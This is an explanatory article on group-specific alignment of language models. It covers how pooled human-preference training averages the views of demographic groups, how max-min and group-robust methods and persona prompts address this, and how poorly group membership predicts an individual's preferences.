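# Group-specific alignment: training a language model for one demographic group, or one model per group

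## What it means to align a model to one group

Group-specific alignment means training a language model on the judgements of one demographic group, so that the model answers as that group would want. "Alignment" here means only making a model's behaviour fit what some set of people want from it. Companies that build chat assistants usually pool judgements from the people they happen to have hired and train one model for everybody.

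For most requests, such as converting miles into kilometres, it hardly matters whose judgements a model is trained on. It matters for a question like "Should the city expand car-free streets?", an example from the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026). Suppose that people with limited mobility, many of whom reach shops and clinics by car, mostly want to keep current access, and that young adults without cars mostly want the streets closed to cars. (The split is invented.) If both groups ask a chat assistant for a recommendation, an answer that argues for broad expansion suits the young adults and fails the others, and a cautious answer in the middle may satisfy neither.

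Group-specific alignment can mean training one model for a single group or a set of models for several groups. A disability organisation, for example, might commission a model for its members and train it only on their judgements. The organisation needs data from just one group, and its members identify themselves by joining. A city might instead run one model for each group it recognises, with a router that decides which model handles each request. The city needs a list of groups, enough labellers in each, and a way to tell which group each user belongs to.

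### How a model learns what people prefer

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in web text. Asked for the capital of France, such a model may continue with more questions about capitals instead of answering, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method that turned these predictors into assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version of that method, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT in three steps.

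1. **Demonstrations.** Labellers, the people whose judgements become training data, write the response they would like to see to a prompt. The developers train the model to imitate these responses. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparisons.** The model writes several responses to the same prompt and a labeller ranks them. Every ranking breaks down into preference pairs, two responses with one marked as the better. OpenAI showed its labellers between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. From the pairs, on some 33,000 prompts, the developers train a reward model, which gives any response a score that predicts what labellers prefer.
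3. **Optimisation.** The policy, meaning the language model that produces the responses, answers another 31,000 or so prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point, because the reward model's scores are only accurate for text resembling what it saw in training.

The reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities. In words: every response has a score, and the chance that a labeller prefers response A to response B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. In symbols, with r(A) for the score of A as a response to the given prompt:

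P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives response A a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs, so the largest corrections come from pairs where the model scored the rejected response well above the chosen one.

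The score depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who is judging, so pooling people's judgments can fail a minority whose preferences differ from everyone else's.

The three steps are laborious. Developers have to train several models and keep sampling from one of them throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. They began with the aim of the third step, which is to maximise the score minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a fixed reference model. That problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response y, multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the same equation gives the score in terms of the policy:

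r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy assigns to the response and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

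Direct preference optimization, or DPO, makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective as the reinforcement learning it replaced. DPO made training simpler, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption that each response has one score. Pooled DPO therefore ignores differences between groups, just as a pooled reward model does.

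Adapters make it practical to store one base model and a small file for each group, rather than a full model for each. The method in *LoRA* (2021) freezes each large weight matrix W and learns only a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 8 (eight columns in B, eight rows in A) holds 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

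Training recipes have grown since 2022. Lambert describes preference training as one of several stages, alongside large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, used about a million preference pairs. Many newer teams use another AI model instead of human labellers to compare responses. It still matters whose preferences count. The correct answer to a mathematics problem is the same for every group, so contested judgements still enter mainly through the preference stage, and a developer who uses an AI model for the comparisons takes on whatever preferences that model already has.

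### "Who are we aligning to?"

The InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al.) says that OpenAI fitted the model to three particular groups of people. The first was about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The second group was the researchers, who wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The third was OpenAI's customers, whose prompts made up most of the comparison data. They had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

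The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Much of their disagreement was probably noise in judging which of two decent answers was better, rather than a clash of values. Researchers on an earlier project also agreed with each other 73% of the time when comparing summaries, which leave little room for moral conflict. Only about 1% of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model asked for a moral judgement, and about 8% asked for an opinion.

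The team also split its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and predicted the choices of the fifth. The models were 69.6% accurate, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose data they were trained on. Within this pool, one labeller could therefore stand in for another fairly well. But all the labellers had passed the same screening test, which partly measured agreement with OpenAI's researchers, so the result gives little evidence about people who would never have entered the pool.

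Ouyang and colleagues did not think that a wider pool would settle the matter. They wrote that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and that no system will make trade-offs everyone endorses. One path forward, they suggested, was to build models that developers could condition on the preferences of a certain group, or easily fine-tune or prompt to represent it, so that groups with different values could use different models. This is group-specific alignment in outline. They named three difficulties with it:

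- A group's model may still affect the wider society.
- Somebody has to decide whose preferences to condition on.
- Every group needs a way to be represented, and a way to opt out of processes that may harm it.

They also mentioned a milder remedy that keeps a single model. When a text mainly concerns a minority group, developers could give more weight to labellers from that group.

Their proposal refers to groups "who endorse different values". Most later work, and most of the evidence, concerns groups defined by age, sex, income, nationality or party. These demographic labels are a proxy for values, and researchers have to measure how good a proxy they are.

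### A definition

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, give the idea a compact form. Take a base model π₀ that already follows instructions, a group g, and a body of data D_g from the answers of people in that group. Group alignment applies a procedure M to the model and the data, and the result is the group-aligned model:

π_g = M(π₀, D_g)

In their own experiments, D_g comes from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They rewrote the survey questions as chat requests and produced replies arguing for each option. In every preference pair, the chosen reply argues for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argues for a different one. They used only questions that more than 30 members of the group had answered. They also dropped questions on which all the groups under comparison had the same most common answer,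 because these don't show what sets a group apart. This makes training efficient, but the model then trains only on questions where the groups disagree. It can therefore learn to invent differences where groups agree, which Wu and Bodhwani warn amplifies stereotypes.

The procedure M can be a persona prompt, an instruction that tells the model which group to answer for. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it works on nearly any model, including those whose weights the developer cannot access. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of how well group-aligned models represent their groups, compares persona prompts with fine-tuning or training an adapter on the group's data, which requires computing power and access to the weights. The study also cites earlier findings that persona prompts miss the variety of opinion within a group and often produce stereotypes. A persona prompt reduces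 D_g to a label. The model's answers for "people with limited mobility" then come from text about such people in its earlier training data, and no one in the group need have been asked for their views.

The definition specifies the inputs but not what counts as success. Zhao and colleagues use opinion match, which they measure as the share of survey questions on which the model favours the group's most common answer. They do not claim that the model reproduces the spread of views within the group.

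### Other ways of handling disagreement

A developer can take disagreement seriously without building group models. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism, and the car-free streets example shows how much they differ.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The Overton window is political science's term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. If asked about the streets, the model would present the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions, and for leaving things as they are. Both invented groups would find their view in the reply, but neither would get a recommendation. Deciding which answers count as reasonable is the hard part. If the developer draws the window badly, the model presents weak positions as if they were as sound as strong ones.

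A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical figures, 50% of people want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, so the model should answer in those proportions over many conversations. This is the right aim for simulating a survey but an odd one for giving advice, because each person gets an answer picked at random. The approach also depends on choosing the right population. If one group is 80% in favour of a measure and another group of equal size is 20% in favour, a model that swaps the two figures still matches the combined population's 50% exactly, but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

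A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a stated perspective. Group alignment is a form of steerable pluralism, and Zhao and colleagues classify their own work this way. If the hypothetical split above were one group's opinion, their kind of model would recommend broad expansion every time, which half of the group had not chosen. Sorensen and colleagues see this risk in steering generally, because broad attributes can hide differences among the people they are meant to describe.

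Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerable if it can reflect any of a list of attributes on request. The city's set of models fits this definition more closely than the disability organisation's single model, because a set of group models behind a router can do this as a system. A single model with one group's preferences trained into its weights may not be able to. Sorensen and colleagues say that models aligned so heavily to one attribute that nobody can steer them elsewhere fail people who do not share it. Whether that counts against the organisation's model depends on who uses it.

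Personalisation fits a model to an individual rather than a group. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as related to pluralistic alignment but distinct from it, because a system can predict one user's preferences well without representing the disagreements within any population, and can match the proportions of views in a population while answering a particular user badly. People with similar backgrounds still differ. A group model can answer a new user without any history, but it would misjudge a wheelchair user who wants the streets closed to cars. A personal model would serve that user better once it had enough of their choices to learn from.

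## What a single model does when groups disagree

Training on pooled judgements averages the groups' preferences, weighting each group by the number of judgements it supplied. A small group with unusual preferences barely moves the average. Optimisation can then make the model almost always give an answer that the average only modestly favours. This is the main technical argument for giving groups their own models.

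### From pooled pairs to an average

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive the averaging for a standard reward model. Take one prompt and two responses, A and B. Group u supplies a share η_u of the judgements, and its members prefer A with probability p_u. Across the whole pool, the fraction of preference pairs that mark A as better is

p = Σ η_u p_u

The reward model predicts some probability q that a labeller prefers A. Its average loss is

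loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The groups enter this formula only through p, so two populations with the same p give the same training signal, however different their make-up. The slope of the loss is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is zero when q = p. The best prediction is therefore the share-weighted average, and under Bradley-Terry it corresponds to a score gap of

r(A) − r(B) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

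One list of scores can exactly reproduce the averaged probability for a single pair of responses. With many responses, it usually can't reproduce every averaged probability, so training finds the closest fit.

Suppose response A recommends closing more streets to cars and response B recommends keeping current access. A group that makes up 80% of labellers prefers A with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer A with probability 0.2. The pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the score gap is ln(0.76/0.24), or about 1.15.

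As before, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the results are:

| Training data | Prefers A | Score gap | Policy gives A, β = 1 | Policy gives A, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 0.90 | 2.20 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Everyone, pooled | 0.76 | 1.15 | 76% | 99% |
| Minority only | 0.20 | −1.39 | 20% | 0.4% |

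At β = 0.25, the pooled model gives A to members of the minority 99% of the time, though they would choose it only 20% of the time. A model trained only on the minority's preferences would almost never give A.

Pooling moved the preference from 0.20 to 0.76, and the small β then sharpened 0.76 to 99%. Training separate models removes the effect of pooling but not the sharpening. If the minority's 0.20 means that a fifth of its members always want the streets closed, the minority's own model fails those members just as the pooled model fails the minority.

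The average also gives every choice equal weight, however much is at stake for the labeller. A labeller who would lose access to a clinic counts the same as one who mildly prefers quiet streets. With these preferences, the second group would have to supply more than 57% of the judgements before the pooled policy favoured B.

The starting model matters too, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out. If the reference model gives A 99% of the time and labellers prefer B three times out of four, the trained policy still gives A about 97% of the time at β = 1. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, a response the reference model never gives stays at zero whatever the labellers choose. A group that trains its own model from the same starting point faces the same problem.

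### How much a group loses, at least

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on what they call the alignment gap, which measures how much a group loses from this averaging. They score policies by the group's own reward function minus the usual penalty for drift, weighted by β. The gap is the difference in score between the best policy for the group and the pooled policy. The lower bound is larger when the group's preferences are more distinct, when the group supplies a smaller share of the judgements, and when β is smaller.

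A group's distinctness, written ε, is the distance between its preferences and those of some other group j, minus the distance between j and whichever remaining group is farthest from j. For a choice between two responses, distance is the difference in the probability of preferring A. With only two groups there is nothing to subtract, so ε in the streets example is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Multiplying ε by the 80% of labellers outside the minority gives 0.56, which is exactly the distance between the pooled 0.76 and the minority's 0.20. For the majority, the same calculation gives only 0.14.

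The theorem doesn't cover groups for which ε is zero or negative, including groups with middling views. If three groups prefer A with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the middle group is never the most distant from either of the others. It can still lose a lot, because if the groups' shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, the pooled probability is 0.78, compared with the middle group's 0.5.

The proof assumes unlimited data, one group that is more distant than any other, and a reward that is a linear function of fixed, bounded features, whereas neural reward models usually learn their features. The last step also drops a square, so the printed bound contains ε(1 − η) when the argument supports only the smaller ε²(1 − η)². Distinctness and share still affect the bound in the same directions, so the theorem is a reasonable guide to which groups lose from pooling, but not to how much they lose.

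More importantly, the theorem covers only rewards that don't depend on who is asking. If the score can depend on the group as well as the prompt, one reward model can have a gap of 2.20 for the majority and −1.39 for the minority, without having to average them. The theorem therefore supports telling groups apart, but not specifically training separate models. A single model could tell them apart using a label in the prompt or an adapter chosen by demographic profile.

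### Pooling in experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect in a small experiment with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They used simulated labellers, of whom 80% preferred film reviews with a positive tone and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary training on the combined preferences produced reviews that were very positive and too long for the minority.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the labellers. One group wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field would understand. With equal numbers in each group, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was twice as large as the other, accuracy for the minority fell to 49%. At ten to one, it was 42%, worse than chance, while accuracy for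 the majority was 72%. The groups had opposite tastes by design, so the experiment shows how a single reward model can favour the majority, but not how often this happens with real groups.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran a closer test with real survey answers. They used OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues' (2023) *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They compared two groups at a time, by party, education or religion, and kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers differed. For each pair, they built eleven training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters in several ways that combined imitation of the answers with DPO and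 reinforcement learning.

On questions that the training data covered, every route exaggerated the imbalance. When one group supplied 70% of the answers, for instance, the models agreed with it on more than 70% of the questions where they matched either group. The pattern also held when Liu and colleagues used the full spread of probabilities instead of each model's top answer. Imitation alone and the routes ending in DPO exaggerated the imbalance most. On questions outside the training data, the models leaned the same way, but less strongly.

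When the model reasoned before answering, its agreement with each group roughly matched that group's share of the mixture, so a group with 70% of the answers got about 70% agreement. Reasoning therefore removes most of the sharpening but leaves the averaging in place. A minority still gets little of what it wants, though roughly in proportion to its share.

A lopsided model can be hard to repair. In the same study, a second round of imitation on balanced data brought Llama-3.1-8B back to an even split between Democratic and Republican answers from any starting point. DPO on balanced data left the model close to where it began, and correcting an extreme lean took training data with a clear majority of answers from the opposing party. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models only on a lopsided model's answers to mathematics, exam and common-sense questions, and the smaller models picked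 up its political lean in every combination they tried.

A reward model can also inherit a lean from its base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. One developer had trained a Gemma reward model and a Llama reward model on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". The difference was already present in the base models, and it persisted when the team trained new reward models on identical data. A group that collects its own judgements will therefore still get a model with some of the lean of whichever base model it picks.

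### Whose opinions the default models match

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 OpinionQA questions and compared the answers with those of 60 American demographic groups. They measured how far the probabilities a model gave to the options would have to move along the answer scale to match a group's answers. Their opinion match score runs from 0 to 1. If a whole group chose one option on a four-point scale and the model always chose an adjacent option, the score would be 0.67.

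Each of the 60 groups matched the general public better than any model did. Models trained only to predict text were closest to people with moderate views and lower incomes. Those that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The base model davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives. Training on human feedback widened the gap and lowered both scores, to 0.721 and 0.683 for text-davinci-003.

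The fall for both groups looks like the sharpening in the streets example. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas people in any group disagree. The model had moved towards the most common liberal answer, so it matched the range of answers that liberals give less closely.

All nine models matched some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and frequent churchgoers. OpenAI's published account of its InstructGPT labellers listed almost nobody over 65. This is consistent with the poor match for older people but doesn't prove the cause, because information about the labellers behind OpenAI's commercial models is not public. No model consistently matched one group across topics, and even the generally liberal ones matched conservatives on religion. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* cites later work that found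 most models favour particular policies but did not establish a consistent ideology across subjects.

These models are now outdated. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) repeated the party comparison on GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model that is also no longer current. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans, a modest gap of 0.047.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined the same question in seven open reward models, mostly with data gathered in 2024. How closely opinions matched overall depended mainly on the model, but the order of the groups was fairly consistent across models, with a rank correlation of 0.67 over all groups and 0.91 for income groups. The best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education, almost the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models. Feedback training evidently does not favour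 the same people in every model, so a developer has to measure each model to learn whose opinions it matches.

### Telling the model which group to answer for

A persona prompt is the easiest way to give a single model the information that pooling removes. Santurkar and colleagues tried it for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, using three versions of the prompt and counting only the best version for each question. Most models came somewhat closer to the group in the prompt, but by similar amounts for most groups, so none of the gaps between groups disappeared. Elle found even less movement in reward models, and most of them matched a group better without the prompt.

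Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and several open models on four questions from the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a respondent's country, sex, age, education, employment, marital status and survey wave, with up to 687 profiles per question. The models' median accuracy score was 0.83 out of 1, but giving every profile the same average answer did at least as well in 157 of 164 tests.

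Da Silva and colleagues tested whether the models reproduced which profiles differed most from each other. They ranked the pairs of profiles by how far apart their answers were, once in the survey and once in the model. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.06, where a perfect model would score 1. The most common error was too little difference between groups. Some models produced too much difference, but nearly always between the wrong groups.

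Two other studies support the same conclusion. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards the group named. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6-sol, the survey records of real people on a panel about whether to resume a construction project. When two groups in the panel differed by more than five points, the models usually identified the more supportive one, but their estimates of each group's support were wrong by 10 to 32 points on average, depending on the model. All six correctly gave the panel's recommendation when asked directly, without a persona, but did not use this information when answering in character.

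Naming a group in the prompt is thus a poor substitute for the group's own judgements, at least on survey questions. Training a model on the groups' answers does not always work either. Da Silva and colleagues tested a small open model fine-tuned on the answers of demographic subgroups, and it was still weakest at reproducing which groups differ.

### Training one model for the worst-served group

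A developer can also keep a single model and change the training objective. Ordinary training maximises the average score, so a large group can outweigh a small one. Max-min training instead maximises the score of the group with the lowest score.

Chakraborty and colleagues train a single policy in two stages, without needing demographic labels. They start with several reward models, assign each labeller to the one that best predicts that person's choices, retrain each reward model on its assigned labellers, and repeat. In their Tulu2-7B experiment, this sorted every simulated labeller correctly within four rounds. They then train the policy by finding, at each step, the group with the lowest expected score under its own reward model and updating the policy to raise that score.

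The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's taste, preferred the trained model to the original Tulu2-7B. Ordinary training used ten majority labellers for each minority labeller.

| Majority taste / minority taste | Ordinary: majority | Ordinary: minority | Max-min: majority | Max-min: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a pupil / for a PhD student | 55.1 | 45.1 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
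| Concise / detailed | 54.0 | 46.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 56.0 | 45.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |

The minority gained 10 to 15 points and the majority lost nothing. Compared with the best ordinary run at any ratio, the majority lost only about one point, too little to detect with 50 test prompts. No answer can be both friendly and unfriendly, so part of the gain probably reflects a general improvement over the original model that GPT-4 rewarded whichever group's preferences it was applying. In the GPT-2 experiment, the max-min model wrote reviews that were both short and positive, but those two preferences were already compatible.

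When wishes do conflict, the majority can lose a lot. In the streets example, if each group's less-preferred response scores zero, max-min equalises the two groups' expected scores by cutting how often the policy gives A, the answer that 80% of labellers mostly want, from 99% to 39%. The result would be the same if the minority were 2% of labellers instead of 20%, because max-min ignores group size. The 39% also depends on the arbitrary choice of zero point. If each group's two scores are centred on zero instead, the policy gives A 50% of the time. Bradley-Terry fixes only the difference between two scores, so the preference data cannot settle which version treats the groups fairly.

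Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid much of this conflict by putting the group's name in the prompt during training. One policy can then learn to give A to one group and B to the other. They train with DPO or a close variant and give each group a weight. When the policy does badly on a group's preference pairs, that group's weight rises, so its pairs count for more in later updates. A correction for the number of pairs keeps small groups from falling behind just because they supplied less data.

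Researchers tested the method on Gemma-2B, a small open model, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Adding the group weights to the same training raised accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. The weights shifted towards the two countries that had started behind.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst-served group can lower average performance. They offer a setting that trades that group's performance against the average, but they leave open how to choose it. When the groups are of similar size and equally easy to learn, the method has no significant advantage over ordinary training. It also needs a group label on every preference pair and every request, the same information a router needs to choose between separate models.

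## Drawing the groups, and how much membership reveals

Group weights and separate models both require a list of groups, so someone has to choose an attribute, such as age or political party, and decide how finely to divide people by it. Membership in a demographic group usually predicts little about one person's preferences, although it predicts a great deal on some questions. If the groups are poorly chosen, several models can end up serving people no better than one would.

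### Choosing the attributes

The right attribute for grouping people depends on which quality they are rating. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and asked each to rate five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as less toxic and less stereotyped than women did. Age affected only ratings of helpfulness, while politics and ethnicity affected ratings of sensitivity and emotional awareness. When the team later trained models for separate groups, it left out age because it was training on ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness. A team training on ratings of helpfulness would have had reason to keep age and drop the other attributes.

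Useful attributes also vary by country. In *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), a language model picked the relevant attributes for each question in each country. On the VITAL benchmark, it picked an average of between three and four different sets of attributes per question. Adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender brought predicted answers much closer to real ones on VITAL, and slightly closer on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions. Adding education as well made almost no difference.

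Many developers take their categories from a survey or census, which lets them compare their labellers with the population. They also adopt its decisions about who counts as a group. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) had a Hispanic category for Americans but not for Britons, whose options were Asian, Black, White and Other.

Self-identification lets people decide for themselves whether they belong to the group, as in the disability organisation's case, but the model will then reflect the people who join. They may differ from people with limited mobility who don't think of themselves as disabled. A developer can also ignore demographics and group labellers who make similar judgements.

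### Belonging to several groups at once

Suppose a city trains a model on the judgements of 1,000 young adults without cars, 50 of whom have limited mobility. Only 20% of those 50 want more streets closed to cars, compared with 90% of the other 950. Overall, 86.5% do, so the model gives everyone in the group a recommendation in favour of more closures. A 25-year-old wheelchair user gets that recommendation if the city groups its users by age, but probably the opposite one if it groups them by mobility.

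A model trained for one attribute is therefore still a pooled model with respect to all the others.

Crossing the attributes is the obvious remedy, but it quickly multiplies the number of groups. Two political, two gender, three education, three income and three marital categories make 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. If Ali and colleagues' 1,095 labellers were spread evenly, each combination would contain about ten people. At five responses each, those ten would rate 50 responses, whereas OpenAI collected comparisons on some 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. Even 30 people per combination would require 3,240 labellers, and adding three age bands would triple that.

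Real populations are also uneven. Suppose a group is defined by five attributes: a party shared by half of the labellers, a gender shared by half, an education level shared by a fifth, an income level shared by a fifth and a marital status shared by a tenth. If these attributes are independent, the group should contain one person in a thousand, or about one of the 1,095 labellers.

Researchers often respond by dropping the small combinations. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, crossed three features and analysed only the ten largest resulting groups. This keeps the statistics manageable but excludes people with unusual combinations of features, whom crossing was supposed to help.

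A developer can instead estimate a separate effect for each attribute and add the effects up. Petrova and colleagues do this for age, ethnicity and politics. For their American participants, ten adjustments per model (three for age, four for ethnicity and three for politics) replace 36 combinations. This assumes that being over 55 shifts a Democrat's preferences by the same amount as a Republican's, and if it doesn't, the sum will be wrong for some people.

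Persona prompts can describe any combination of attributes without needing labellers, but extra detail often makes them worse. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) compared a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's internal representations of different personas. The average distance between them was about 60% smaller for the most detailed personas than for those with only an age and a gender. In marketing tests, the age-and-gender personas predicted people's behaviour with 62% accuracy, compared with 51% to 53% for elaborate customer profiles. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) tested attributes singly and in combination, and also found that adding more of them can lower agreement with human judgements.

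### How much membership predicts

Petrova and colleagues' HUMAINE study measured how much groups differ in their preferences when people use chat assistants for their own purposes. The team recruited 23,404 people through Prolific, which supplies participants for online research, and divided them into 22 overlapping groups by age, ethnicity and politics in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side. After at least three turns, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie. The team used these choices to rank 28 models for each group, with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows for ties.

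Models' ranks within a group differed from their overall ranks by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, 1.3 across ethnic groups and 1.5 across political groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

If a group's ranking were unrelated to the overall one, the average difference among 28 models would be about nine places, so even the age groups' rankings had a lot in common. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate, so a slight difference in taste could move one of them several places. People sought information in 72% of HUMAINE's conversations and personal advice in about 11%; the study did not focus on contested questions. Age mattered most of the three attributes studied, which did not include gender, education or income.

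A difference between group averages doesn't show that membership predicts what individual members think. Assuming that it does is the ecological fallacy, which the sociologist W. S. Robinson analysed in 1950. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group find a comment offensive. Despite the 20-point gap, someone who guesses a person's view from their group will be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Two people from the same group will agree 52% of the time, and two people from different groups 48%.

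In the same example, half of the people find the comment offensive, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Group membership therefore explains 4% of the variance, and the other 96% is within groups.

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed three collections of people's judgements of offensiveness. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgements, and labellers from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than labellers from different groups.

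In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the fallacy in machine learning. They trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 labellers would judge the toxicity of online comments, with a separate output layer for each labeller. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation, and as a control they shuffled people among the groups at random. The real groups did no better than the random ones. For women, the model scored 62.25 out of 100 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled ones. Because the model already had examples of each labeller's own judgements, the test did not show whether demographics help it predict the judgements of people who were not in its training data.

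Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on judgements of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, and supplied each labeller's age, gender, race and education. This improved predictions of how labellers in the training data would judge new texts, but gave almost no benefit for new labellers. Most of the apparent gain came from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, because their profile identified them and the model could learn their individual habits.

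A developer who combines attributes until each group has only a handful of labellers risks the same mistake. Detecting it requires a test that includes members of the group who supplied no training data, because new texts labelled by the same people will not reveal it.

Wang and colleagues treat each judgement as the sum of three parts: how people in general see the text, how the person's demographic profile shifts that view, and the person's own peculiarities. Averaging over n people with the same profile divides the variance of the personal part by n but leaves the demographic part in place, so group averages can still reveal demographic effects. In the 60/40 example, with ten labellers from each group, the standard error of the gap is 22 percentage points, which is larger than the gap. With 100 from each group, it falls to 7 points. Ten labellers in each of 108 combinations are therefore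 too few to establish even a 20-point difference on a single question.

Wang and colleagues added demographic profiles to the prompts of nine language models. Accuracy on individual judgements barely changed, rising from 58.7% to 58.9% at best. The correlation with groups' average judgements rose from 0.27 to 0.30, and with the whole population's average from 0.43 to 0.54. But differences between groups largely cancel out across a population, so much of the population-level gain must have come from something other than telling groups apart. The profiles also made models less likely to predict that nearly everyone agrees.

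In a test of whether models could identify the texts that a group finds more or less offensive than its general tendency would suggest, the best method beat chance by less than four percentage points. A group-aligned model needs this ability, because making every answer a little stricter or more lenient would miss the subjects on which the group differs.

### When the groups' averages are far apart

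A developer could reply that a group model only has to give answers that more of the members want, not predict each member's view. A weak predictor can be enough for that when the groups' averages are far apart. The table shows a test of this reply with two groups of equal size and two possible answers, A and B.

| Prefer A: group 1 / group 2 | Variation explained by membership | People satisfied by the best single answer | People satisfied by the best answer for each group |
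|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% / 60% | 5% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% / 20% | 49% | 55% | 85% |

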